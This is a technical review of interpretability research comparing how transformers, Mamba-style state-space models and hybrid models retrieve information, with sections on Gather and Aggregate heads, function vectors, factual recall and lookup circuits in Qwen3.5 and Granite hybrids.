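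Retrieval heads in ordinary transformers also overlap with induction heads. *HeadMem* (2026) selected 16 heads in each of several models by how well they match words in a question to a long context. In Llama, these heads directed about 9% of a question token's attention to the positions just after its earlier occurrences, compared with 0.4% for other heads. Disabling them cut the model's score on a retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4. In Qwen2.5, the selected heads attended to the matching token itself instead of the one after it. Since transformers can differ from each other by one position in where they attend, Mamba's one-token delay is not by itself a sign of a different mechanism.

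Bick and colleagues built on two earlier findings about transformers. They report that Lieberum and colleagues (2023) identified "content gatherer" and "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, while it answered multiple-choice questions. Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads, which copy answers out of long documents, and gave them all a single role. Bick and colleagues argue that the "correct letter" heads do more than choose letters, and that retrieval depends on two kinds of head working together. They were the first of these groups to look for the pair in SSMs.

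### Pruning, ablation and masking

Bick and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with two SSMs, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Falcon-Mamba-7B consists of first-generation Mamba layers. Llamba-8B has Mamba-2 layers, and its developers distilled it from Llama-3.1-8B.

The group began by removing layers one at a time from the end of each model. In Llama, scores on six tests of factual and commonsense knowledge fell gradually, while the MMLU score stayed nearly constant and then dropped sharply. The group stopped just before this drop and called the result a minimal model. They then removed each remaining layer in turn, restoring it before testing the next. Only the last two layers, 16 and 17 in Llama, were critical for MMLU but made little difference to the knowledge tests.

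Next, they zeroed the heads in these two layers one at a time to find the ones that mattered, and removed all the others there. All earlier layers kept all of their heads. The table shows the MMLU scores of the resulting models, where guessing would give 25%:

| Heads kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and Aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
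| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Llama kept one Gather head and one Aggregate head, Llamba kept one Gather head and two Aggregate heads, and Falcon-Mamba kept four channels of each kind out of 8,192 per layer. Removing either of Llama's two heads lowered its score to chance, as expected if the Aggregate head depends entirely on the Gather head. Without one of the two stages, the SSMs kept 38% to 53% of their advantage over chance, so the table does not support Bick and colleagues' description of these scores as near random. Earlier layers may already have placed part of each option's content at its newline, or other routes may carry some of the answer.

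A single head is this important only in the pruned Llama, presumably because pruning removed later heads that can perform part of the same function. In the intact model, the group tested dictionaries of 55 different sizes, with 1,000 examples of each. With 20 pairs in the dictionary, the model answered 85.6% correctly. Removing the Gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing the Aggregate head to 62%. The effect of removing the Aggregate head grew with the size of the dictionary.

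Finally, the group masked the surviving heads so that they could perform only their hypothesized roles. Each Gather head could move information only within an option and into its final token, and each Aggregate head could read only those final tokens. For an SSM, this means writing out the head's mixing matrix and setting the forbidden weights to zero. Bick and colleagues report that all three models kept the same MMLU accuracy under these restrictions.

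The pruning experiment also shows that MMLU requires retrieval in addition to knowledge, which helps explain why SSMs can match transformers on knowledge tests and still do worse on MMLU. Bick and colleagues go further and infer that MMLU mainly measures retrieval, because the minimal Llama scored 66% on MMLU but only 39% on the knowledge tests, where guessing would give about 33%. However, a model that retrieved answer letters perfectly but knew nothing would score only about 25% on MMLU, so the minimal Llama must have kept much of the knowledge that MMLU requires. It may have done poorly on the knowledge tests because they score the full text of each answer, which the model may need its later layers to predict well.

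### How the heads differ in state-space models

Bick and colleagues plotted the mixing matrices of all three models. Llama's Gather and Aggregate heads have sharp patterns. In the SSMs, the Gather heads' weights spread across segment boundaries, and the Aggregate heads give weight to the right newlines but also to neighbouring tokens. The group attributes these smoother patterns to the recurrent state, which blends successive tokens. The limit on the rank of the mixing matrix should hardly matter with only four options, so a lack of sharpness is the more plausible problem.

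The masking result complicates this explanation. If leakage had been lowering the SSMs' MMLU scores, removing it by masking should have raised them, but the scores stayed the same. Smooth patterns may do more harm in long texts with many similar entries, but the masking experiment did not test this.

SSMs also needed more Aggregate heads. The minimal Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. Bick and colleagues take this as a sign that each SSM head can do less, but the units are not comparable. A Llama head carries 128 numbers per token and a Mamba channel carries one. Four channels therefore move much less information than one attention head, and by this measure Falcon-Mamba's retrieval is even more concentrated than Llama's.

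To test other benchmarks, the group started again with intact models. They ranked heads by how much accuracy on the dictionary task fell when each one was removed, then disabled the highest-ranked heads together. The table shows scores before and after disabling 30 heads. Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer.

| Model | MMLU | School mathematics | Facts from web pages | Knowledge tests |
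|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 → 38.7% | 27.3 → 7.8% | 90.8 → 74.0% | 68.5 → 64.4% |
| Zamba2-7B | 65.1 → 54.0% | 60.5 → 18.4% | 91.7 → 43.7% | 70.6 → 67.3% |
| Llamba-8B | 60.7 → 58.1% | not tested | 20.0 → 18.1% | 69.1 → 68.2% |
| Llamba-3B | 52.5 → 41.2% | not tested | 21.3 → 18.1% | 63.8 → 62.6% |

The transformer and the hybrid got much worse at tasks that require retrieval but only slightly worse on the knowledge tests. The size of the drop also depended on the question format. On a set of science questions, disabling 30 heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 54.9% to 47.9% in the usual format, but from 84.3% to 53.6% in a conversational version, which requires the model to write out its answer.

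Bick and colleagues attribute Llamba-8B's small losses to redundancy, with many weak heads sharing the work. Their head rankings suggest a simpler explanation. None of the three heads that were critical for MMLU in the minimal Llamba is among the 50 highest-ranked heads for the dictionary task, so disabling the top 30 would have left those three in place. On extracting facts from web pages, Llamba-8B scored only 20% before any heads were disabled, so its score could not fall far. The disabled heads were far from redundant on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where Llamba's perplexity rose from 4.1 to 7.4 and Llama's from 3.4 to 7.3. The smaller Llamba-3B also didn't show the gradual decline expected from redundancy, losing almost all of its 11 points on MMLU when the first ten heads were disabled.

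The published ranking for Llama may belong to a different model. It contains no head numbered above 23, although each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads. Bick and colleagues cite it as showing that heads 24 and 27 in layer 17 are especially effective, but neither is on the list. Such rankings also depend on small details of the prompt. When the dictionary prompt ended without a space, individual heads had clear effects with only 20 to 30 pairs, but with a space at the end, similar effects required much longer dictionaries.

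### Restoring and removing attention

Two more experiments tested whether softmax attention is better suited to the Aggregate stage. The first used Zamba2-7B, which applies the same two attention layers repeatedly at different depths. Bick and colleagues chose nine heads that were especially important for MMLU, seven in layer 47 and two in layer 59. They set the last row of each head's attention matrix to zero, so these heads no longer passed information to the final token but still passed it to earlier tokens. They left the SSM layers intact.

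MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, which cut the model's advantage over guessing to a quarter, while the average on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. The SSM layers therefore could not take over the final retrieval. They might have learned to do so under different training conditions. Attention was always available for this purpose during training, so training put little pressure on the model to develop a second route.

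The second experiment used a version of Llamba-8B in which each Mamba-2 layer was trained separately to match the output of the corresponding Llama layer, using the output of Llama's previous layer as input. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

Bick and colleagues then put Llama's original layers back one at a time, without further training. Most replacements made little difference or lowered the MMLU score, but restoring layer 17 raised it from 33% to 50%. Restoring only head 24 of that layer gave 44%, and adding head 27 raised it to 50%, so these two heads accounted for the whole improvement. Later work uses this finding to decide which attention heads to keep when converting a transformer.

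The result traces about half of the gap between the two models to one layer, but it is weaker evidence that a Mamba-2 layer cannot perform that layer's function. The fully trained Llamba-8B, which also has no softmax attention, scores 60.7% on MMLU, so Mamba-2 layers can evidently acquire the skill that training each layer separately failed to transfer. The separate training may have failed because it minimised the overall difference between the layers' outputs, and an error in one or two heads added little to that difference even if MMLU performance depended on those heads. Errors in earlier layers could also have made layer 17 less accurate, since each layer was trained only on Llama's own activations.

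### One mechanism or two?

A month after Bick and colleagues' paper first appeared, Arora and colleagues published a seemingly opposite conclusion, that Mamba retrieves answers without the induction that transformers use. They withdrew this claim in their January 2026 revision and suggested that induction through the short convolution may explain what Bick and colleagues saw in larger models.

That brings the two groups' findings closer, but they still differ. In Arora and colleagues' recall task, a Mamba layer binds a key to its value and retrieves the pair in the same layer. Falcon-Mamba's Gather and Aggregate channels are in successive layers, 35 and 36 of 64, so the first can pass its summary to the second through the residual stream. The length of the segments could explain the difference. A short filter can bind a one-token key to a one-token value, but not the first and last tokens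 of a longer answer option.

Bick and colleagues' masking experiment shows that a few heads, restricted to the proposed routes, are sufficient in the last two layers of a pruned model. The experiment does not constrain the earlier layers, so two different algorithms could pass it. In one, each newline stores an option and its letter, and the Aggregate head compares the options at the end. In the other, the earlier layers evaluate each option in turn, since the question comes first, and the newline stores the result. The Aggregate head then only has to find the option already marked as correct. A transformer could use the first algorithm and an SSM the second, and masking would give the same result for both.

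Patching could test whether the newline after "Access Point" stores only the option and its letter or also whether the option is correct. An experimenter could record the activation at that newline in a prompt with the same options but a different question, then insert it into the original prompt. The model should still answer "B" if the newline stores only the option and its letter, but its answer should change if the newline also stores whether the option is correct. The dictionary task avoids this ambiguity because the prompt doesn't indicate which key matters until after the whole list. But Bick and colleagues masked heads only on MMLU, and their dictionary results for pure SSMs come from the Llamba models.

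Llamba is weak evidence that the two architectures arrive at the same mechanism independently, because it was trained to imitate Llama. It is therefore unsurprising that its Gather and Aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Among the pure SSMs, the independent evidence comes from Falcon-Mamba and consists of tests of eight channels on one benchmark.

Ablation results in first-generation Mamba also need careful controls. When Jiang and Zhang disabled channels that respond to the start of a text in one such model, retrieval failed. It failed just as completely when they instead disabled a control set of equally active channels without that specialisation. In a Mamba-2 model, disabling the corresponding control set left retrieval intact. Jiang and Zhang disabled far more channels than Bick and colleagues did, so their result does not contradict the finding in Falcon-Mamba, but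 it shows that many different sets of channels can be necessary for retrieval in the original Mamba.

Bick and colleagues concentrate on how sharply the Aggregate heads read, and their account also leaves out one reason SSMs fail at retrieval. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) found a problem in what the model writes to its state. The study gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models needed to keep only one ten-digit number, but they still made many errors, and accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Placing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

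The cause was the step size Δ, which controls how strongly Mamba-2 writes each token to its state. Yarden and colleagues recorded Δ for the ten digits when the entry had the extra word, and patched these values into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level seen with the word, and the reverse patch lowered it to the level seen without the word. Increasing Δ for those digits made retrieval nearly perfect, which also shows that the models could read the number once they had stored it strongly enough.

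Without the extra word, a simple classifier could reliably tell from a token's activations whether the token belonged to the requested entry only after nearly ten layers. The values of Δ took several more layers to reflect this. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already treated it like a number from any other entry. More precise Aggregate heads would not solve this, because they can read only what the state has kept.

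## Function vectors and factual recall without softmax attention

Retrieval heads find information that the prompt states outright. Language models can also infer a task from a few examples and recall facts stored in their weights. In transformers, researchers explain task inference partly by function vectors, and factual recall by a sequence of steps that usually ends with attention heads extracting the answer. The evidence for both is fairly good in the original Mamba. Mamba-2 recalls facts in a similar way, but function vectors barely work in it, and it is unclear why.

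### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry information about a task once a transformer has inferred it. For example, a prompt might contain "hot: cold", "early: late" and "wet: dry", and end with "tall:". The model should answer "short", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites.

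The method first averages each head's output at the last token over many such prompts. It then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and runs the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from the intact prompts:

effect of a head = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

If the replacement raises the probability of "short" from 0.10 to 0.25, the effect is 0.15. A head's average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of this effect over many prompts and tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the highest AIE. Todd and colleagues used ten heads for GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters.

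"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream, instead of the vector built from selected heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow and does not contain the answer.

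### Six models with and without attention

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, applied this method to two transformers, two hybrids, Mamba and Mamba-2. They separated tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, from tasks that require understanding a passage, such as classifying its sentiment. To steer a model, they added each selected head's average output back to that head at the last token of a prompt without examples. They steered 2% to 20% of the heads at a time.

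The table shows how much each model learned from 16 correct examples. The scores are macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each possible answer equal weight. The last column describes steering on the knowledge tasks.

| Model | Units ranked by AIE | Knowledge tasks, 0 → 16 examples | Passage tasks, 0 → 16 examples | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 attention heads | 24.8 → 68.0 | 33.8 → 48.6 | Clear gain |
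| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 attention heads | 36.1 → 69.6 | 27.7 → 38.1 | Clear gain |
| Hymba-1.5B (hybrid) | 800 attention heads, 32 Mamba layers | 23.1 → 60.4 | 32.9 → 39.6 | Gain, mostly from attention |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 192 attention heads, over 2,000 Mamba-2 heads | 25.0 → 62.6 | 34.5 → 35.0 | Gain, mostly from attention |
| Mamba-1.4B | 48 layers | 13.9 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 36.4 | Clear gain |
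| Mamba-2-1.3B | 3,072 heads | 20.5 → 60.7 | 34.1 → 34.5 | Almost none |

Wang, Tse and Zhu plot the steering gains as curves without stating their sizes. The contrast they describe is still striking, because Mamba-2 learned the knowledge tasks from examples about as well as Mamba did. Its heads also mattered for the tasks, since replacing the top heads' outputs with their averages over all tasks of the same kind changed Mamba-2's performance about as much as it changed the other models'.

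On the passage tasks, function vectors explained little in any architecture. Steering lowered Qwen's scores, and steering the Mamba layers of either hybrid lowered that hybrid's scores. Mamba-2 and Zamba2 showed little improvement to explain, since 16 examples raised their scores by half a point or less. Both models did learn from the examples when the group consistently swapped the labels, which created a rule the models could not already know.

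The evidence that hybrids depend on their attention heads is stronger for Zamba2 than for Hymba. Fewer than a tenth of Zamba2's heads are attention heads, yet steering them produced most of the gain. In Hymba, 96% of the ranked units are attention heads, so even a random ranking would put mostly attention heads at the top. Hymba's Mamba layers also contributed, since steering attention alone produced less gain than steering both. In a test that disabled one unit at a time on knowledge tasks with correct examples, disabling the Mamba part of Hymba's first layer caused the largest drop.

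### Does Mamba-2 use another mechanism?

Wang, Tse and Zhu speculate that Mamba-2 learns from examples without function vectors, perhaps because its heads are too small to represent a task. But small heads alone cannot be the explanation, because a head in Mamba-2-1.3B outputs 64 numbers, the same as a head in Llama-3.2-1B, where steering works.

The comparison between Mamba-2 and the original Mamba is uneven because Wang, Tse and Zhu treated each layer of the original as a single head. Steering the top 20% of heads therefore changed nine entire layers in Mamba but 614 small heads in Mamba-2, and those heads could leave out much of what any one layer encodes about the task. Treating a layer as one head is also somewhat arbitrary, since Bick and colleagues counted each channel of the original Mamba as a head. In a fairer test, Wang, Tse and Zhu steered all the heads of one layer at a time.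 They report a significant role for Mamba's middle layers and mention no such effect in Mamba-2, which is some evidence for a real difference.

The ranking of heads may also be unreliable. The group estimated AIE from 25 samples with one random seed, whereas Yin and Steinhardt used 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks. Noise distorts a ranking of 3,072 small effects more than a ranking of 48 large ones. One sign of this problem is that Mamba-2's top 20% of heads for knowledge tasks and its top 20% for passage tasks shared only 20.9% of their members, about what two random selections would share. Llama's top 20% also overlapped no more than chance. Mamba-2's top 2% overlapped more, with six of 61 heads in common where chance would give about one. A small core of Mamba-2 heads may thus matter for both kinds of task, but most of the top 20% could be either specialised or noise.

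Mamba-2 is also not the only model on which this method works poorly. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models, which are transformers with softmax attention, perform tasks without examples. The six models in the steering comparison have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on different data, so even a real difference between them might not be due to the architecture.

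If Mamba-2 does represent tasks elsewhere, the recurrent state is an obvious candidate. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) found that the states of the original 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba cluster by task. Two examples were usually enough to match a new state to the right task in a stored collection. The clusters alone are weak evidence, because tasks that Mamba could not learn also formed them, so they may partly reflect the words in the prompts. Averaging states gave stronger evidence. The average of eight states, each made from four examples, worked about as well as one state made from all 32.

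*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found that Mamba-2's recurrent state reveals intermediate concepts more clearly than its residual stream on all six kinds of problem tested. The paper did not look for function vectors. A concept that is easy to read from the state can still be hard to use for steering. In one test on Mamba-2, editing the state produced the intended answer to a two-step question in only 1 of 90 trials.

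### How transformers recall a fact

Function vectors concern what a model infers from its prompt. For facts stored in the weights, the standard account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Given "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2 and GPT-J arrive at "Apple" in three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the last token of the subject, "Music", with many facts about the company.
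2. The last token of the prompt takes in the relation, "is owned by".
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the one relevant fact from the enriched subject.

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues projected the subject's vector onto the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 words were related to the subject. Switching off early feed-forward layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%. To test the other steps, they blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a method called attention knockout. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, and blocking attention to the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60%. In 68% of GPT-2's correct answers, at least one attention layer's output pointed most strongly to the word the model chose.

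Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so it must carry out the first step differently if it does so at all.

### Locating and editing facts in Mamba

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) compares Mamba-2.8B, a first-generation Mamba model, with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size. The first experiment used activation patching on 400 facts. One prompt was about which sport Michael Jordan professionally played, and the corrupted version replaced Jordan with Pelé. Restoring the residual stream brought back "basketball" at two places, the last token of the subject in early and middle layers and the last token of the prompt in later layers. Transformers show the same pattern. In Mamba, the switch from the subject token to the prompt's last token came at about layer 46 of 64 and was even sharper than in Pythia.

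The components match less well. The outputs of Mamba's state-space update had a strong effect only at the later place, much like attention. But Mamba had no component like Pythia's feed-forward layers, which have a strong effect only at the earlier place. The layer's output matrix, which follows the gate, mattered most at both places.

Sharma and colleagues next edited facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. To make the model name England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron, ROME takes the input to W at the last subject token as the key k. It then searches for an output v that leads the model to say "England", and changes W so that k produces v. In its simplest form, such an edit is

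new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/|k|²

This is the delta rule with β = 1, applied once to the weights instead of to the state at every token. ROME also adjusts the direction of the change to protect other keys.

The group tried 2,000 edits at each layer, on three matrices. They scored whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether this held for paraphrases, and whether similar subjects kept their own answers. Edits to all three matrices scored highly over a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix scored best. Edits to the gate and output matrices generalised less well to paraphrases when made after about layer 43, which agrees with the patching results.

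These edits are useful, but they are weaker evidence of where Mamba stores facts. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the best layers to edit in a transformer are not necessarily those that patching identifies. An edit can succeed by overriding a fact on its way to the output.

Mamba and Pythia also seem to store facts in a similar way. For each relation, Sharma and colleagues used five examples to fit a linear function that replaces everything the model computes between the enriched subject and the answer. These functions gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models, they did poorly on relations with many possible answers.

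### Cutting the flow between tokens

Attention knockout is harder to apply to Mamba because the short convolution mixes each token into the next three. For example, after removing the contribution of "Tower" to a later token, the tokens just after "Tower" still carry traces of it. In early tests, Sharma and colleagues found that Mamba could often still use a token after they removed its direct contribution, so they blocked the token from influencing any later token within a window of ten layers.

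Blocking the subject hurt factual recall most in the early layers, where Mamba presumably combines the subject's tokens, and in layers 43 to 48, where it passes subject information onwards. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

Endy and colleagues tested this more directly by setting single entries of the mixing matrix to zero over windows of nine layers. They tested Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all of them could recall. In every model, recall relied on the last token reading from the subject in later-middle layers, and further tests on Llama 3 and Mistral gave the same result. This is the best evidence that transformers and state-space models share the extraction step.

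The other routes differed between GPT-2 and the Mamba models. Information from the relation reached the last token mainly in very early layers in GPT-2, but in later layers in the Mamba models. Only GPT-2 depended on the first token of the text. The later transfer from the relation in Mamba is compatible with the results of Sharma and colleagues, who blocked the relation from reaching every later token. Mamba may combine the words of the relation in early layers and pass the result to the last token in later ones.

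The late dependence on relation tokens may have another explanation. In the naming task, Mamba adds a name to its state one token late. If it does the same with the subject of a fact, "Music" enters the state at "is", which Endy and colleagues count as part of the relation. Some of the information that appears to flow from the relation would then be about the subject. No one appears to have tested this.

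One result also raises doubts about the method. In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, stopping the last token from reading its own entry in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, regardless of its original probability. Endy and colleagues do not explain this. Removing information should not normally make a model's prediction almost certain, so the intervention may push the final layers into a state they never reach in ordinary use.

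The group also compared channels with slow and fast decay. Blocking the slowest-decaying third of channels between the subject and the last token did nearly as much harm as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third did almost none. The update rule nearly guarantees this result, because a channel that forgets quickly cannot carry information about the subject across several tokens.

### Comparing the steps

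| Step | GPT-style transformers | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching the subject | Early feed-forward layers, at its last token | Early and middle layers, at its last token, with no specialised component |
| Passing on the relation | Before the subject, from very early layers in GPT-2 | Last token reads relation positions in later layers |
| Extracting the answer | Attention heads in later layers | State-space update in later layers |

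The evidence for extraction is causal in both architectures. Enrichment in Mamba is more of an inference, because Sharma and colleagues showed only that the last subject token matters in the layers where enrichment would be expected. They did not measure whether that token accumulates facts about the subject, which Geva and colleagues did measure in GPT-2.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early feed-forward layers matter most for recall in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers matter more in Qwen models. There is therefore no single transformer recall mechanism to compare with Mamba's, which lacks a specialised component for enrichment.

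Sharma and colleagues suggest that the shared pattern comes from reading text in order. The end of the subject is the first point at which a model has processed the whole name, so it is a natural place to look up facts, whatever the model's architecture. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. Diffusion language models fill in masked words and do not have to work from left to right. In the models studied, the first attention layer already mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and the early feed-forward layers use that mixture to look up the fact. Although these models have attention and feed-forward layers like GPT-2, their recall differs from GPT-2's at the step where Mamba's appears similar.

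## How hybrid models divide retrieval between linear and softmax layers

When Bick and colleagues switched off a few attention heads in the hybrid model Zamba2, its SSM layers could not take over the final step of retrieval. Experiments on newer hybrids confirm that the softmax layers do most of the lookup. They also show that linear layers build the query, so retrieval can fail even when every softmax layer is intact.

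### Hybrid models released in 2025 and 2026

Linear layers usually outnumber softmax layers by at least three to one. Qwen describes its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as eight groups of layers, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax layer. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters and repeats the same group 15 times. Other developers use different linear layers and ratios:

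| Model family | Linear layers | Linear layers per softmax layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 |
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | 6 |
| Granite-4.0-H | Mamba-2 | 9 |

Falcon-H1 instead places attention and SSM heads side by side in every layer. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron-3-Ultra among the newer hybrids.

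MiniMax's M1 model was a hybrid, but M2 went back to softmax attention throughout. MiniMax (2025) said it was still working on more efficient attention, which could not yet definitively beat full attention in a production system. According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, the more efficient designs that MiniMax tried for M2 made the model worse at connecting information from distant parts of a long document.

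### A lookup in Qwen3.5-9B

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) traced how hybrid models look up a word in a short dictionary. Their prompt lists eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asks for the value of "mango". It also supplies the start of the reply, "The value of mango is", followed by the asterisks that begin bold text, so the next token should be "wood".

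In the simplest form of induction, the last token is the key to look up. Here the last token is a formatting mark, so the model has to bring "mango" to that position before attention can form a query that matches the right entry.

Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, with a softmax layer after every three linear layers. Zeng and colleagues first cut the model off after successive layers and checked which of the eight values it ranked highest. Its accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19 (counting from 0), a softmax layer that they call the reader. Including that layer raised accuracy two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's level.

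They then tested each linear block in two ways. To remove a block, they set the output of its linear-attention layers to zero and left its feed-forward networks in place. To transplant a block, they replaced its output at the last token with its output from a second prompt that had the same dictionary but a different question, then checked whether the model answered the second question instead.

These tests led them to propose an Encode–Address circuit with three steps:

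1. The Encode block, in layers 0 to 2, preserves the identity of each token.
2. The Address block, in layers 16 to 18, prepares the last position so that the reader forms a query for "mango".
3. The reader, in layer 19, matches this query against the dictionary and copies "wood".

The evidence for the second step is strong. When Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention using the query from a run without the Address block, the right entry got the most attention in only about half of the prompts. When they kept the original query and used the keys from such a run instead, the right entry got the most attention in every prompt. The block therefore shapes the query and has little effect on the keys.

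The Address block's recurrent state supplies the information about which word to look up. Replacing that state just before the last token with the one from another prompt redirected 99% of answers, while replacing the states of two earlier blocks redirected none. But "mango" is only two tokens before the end of this prompt, so the state may need to carry it only a very short distance. That would fit Allen-Zhu's proposal that linear layers in hybrids are good at using stored knowledge and very short contexts, while attention is needed for recall beyond a few hundred tokens.

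The Encode block is less specific to retrieval. Removing it cut accuracy to 1% but also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to about 1,059, so the model could barely process language. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a linear map that processes each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%. The block therefore does not need to move information between tokens for this task.

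The circuit is also incomplete because it leaves out where the model binds "mango" to "wood", as in the association step of induction. The model needs this binding to retrieve "wood" with a query for "mango". The Encode block cannot be essential for it, since a map that never combines tokens can replace that block, and the Address block is not essential either, since the reader's keys work without it. That leaves the linear and softmax layers between them. Removing any one of the three linear blocks there lowered the reader's attention to the right entry only from 0.83 to between 0.53 and 0.73, so the binding may be redundant or may happen in a softmax layer.

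### Why removing a block can mislead

Removal and transplantation gave opposite impressions of the two blocks:

| Test in Qwen3.5-9B | Encode block | Address block |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | 1% | 100% |
| Reader's attention to the right entry after removal (0.83 in the intact model) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Answers redirected by a transplant | 0% | 99% |

The Address block determines which entry the model retrieves, and a simple linear map can do what the task needs from the Encode block. Accuracy after removing each block would misleadingly suggest that the Encode block is the core of retrieval and the Address block is irrelevant.

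The model stays accurate without the Address block because two later softmax layers, 23 and 27, can still find the entry. They use a weaker signal about the queried word, carried by the linear blocks before them. In the intact model, the Address block's stronger signal overrides this one, so a transplant redirects all three softmax layers. Removing the block still made the model less confident, reducing the gap between the logits of the right value and an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6. With a differently worded prompt that put each value before its key, removing the block lowered accuracy to 76%.

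Smaller hybrids have less redundancy. On the main prompt format, removing the Address block cut accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a Granite-4.0-H model with 1 billion parameters.

Transplants can also miss a circuit if the experimenter tests one block at a time. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block redirected the answer, because different blocks supply the queries of different readers. Zeng and colleagues had to transplant the outputs of five blocks together to redirect 98% of answers. Removing those blocks left accuracy at 100%. In smaller Qwen3.5 models, the first reader influences the later ones, so one Address block can guide them all. The larger models appear to lack this link.

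Size alone does not determine a model's redundancy. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, removing the Address blocks cut accuracy to 34%.

### Exchanging blocks between model families

Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H come from different developers and have different linear layers, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether an Address block from one family would work in the other. Without changing either model's weights, they fitted linear maps that translate the receiving model's activations into the donor's form and the block's output back again.

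The table shows the receiver's accuracy with its Address block removed, replaced by one of two controls, and replaced by the donor's block. One control was a linear map that treats each token separately. The other was the donor's block with the output of its linear-attention layers set to zero.

| Donor → receiver | Block removed | Better control | Donor's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1% | 28% | 92% |
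| Granite-4.0-H-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite-4.0-H-7B | 0% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite-4.0-H-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 46% |

The last exchange was harder for two reasons. The 7-billion-parameter Granite model has a softmax layer between its two Address blocks, and the group ran the blocks in a row without that layer. They also cut Qwen off after layer 19 so that later readers could not compensate, which lowered its accuracy to 75% even with its own block. The exchange's 46% is a partial success at best compared with that 75%.

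The other three results are among the best evidence that two architectures can share more than behaviour. The donor's block has to process the receiver's text, extract the queried word and produce output that the receiver's softmax layer can use. The fitted maps cannot do this themselves because they never combine tokens, and the controls that used only such maps failed.

But the exchange was between two kinds of recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. A transformer also has to bring "mango" to the last position, presumably with an earlier attention head, and Zeng and colleagues did not test whether such a head could replace an Address block. The task uses only 22 different keys, so the maps have to align just a small part of what the two models represent.

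### Beyond an eight-entry dictionary

The two prompts in each transplant contain the same dictionary in the same order, so the copied output could encode either "look up mango" or "look up the fourth entry". Both would redirect the answer in the same way.

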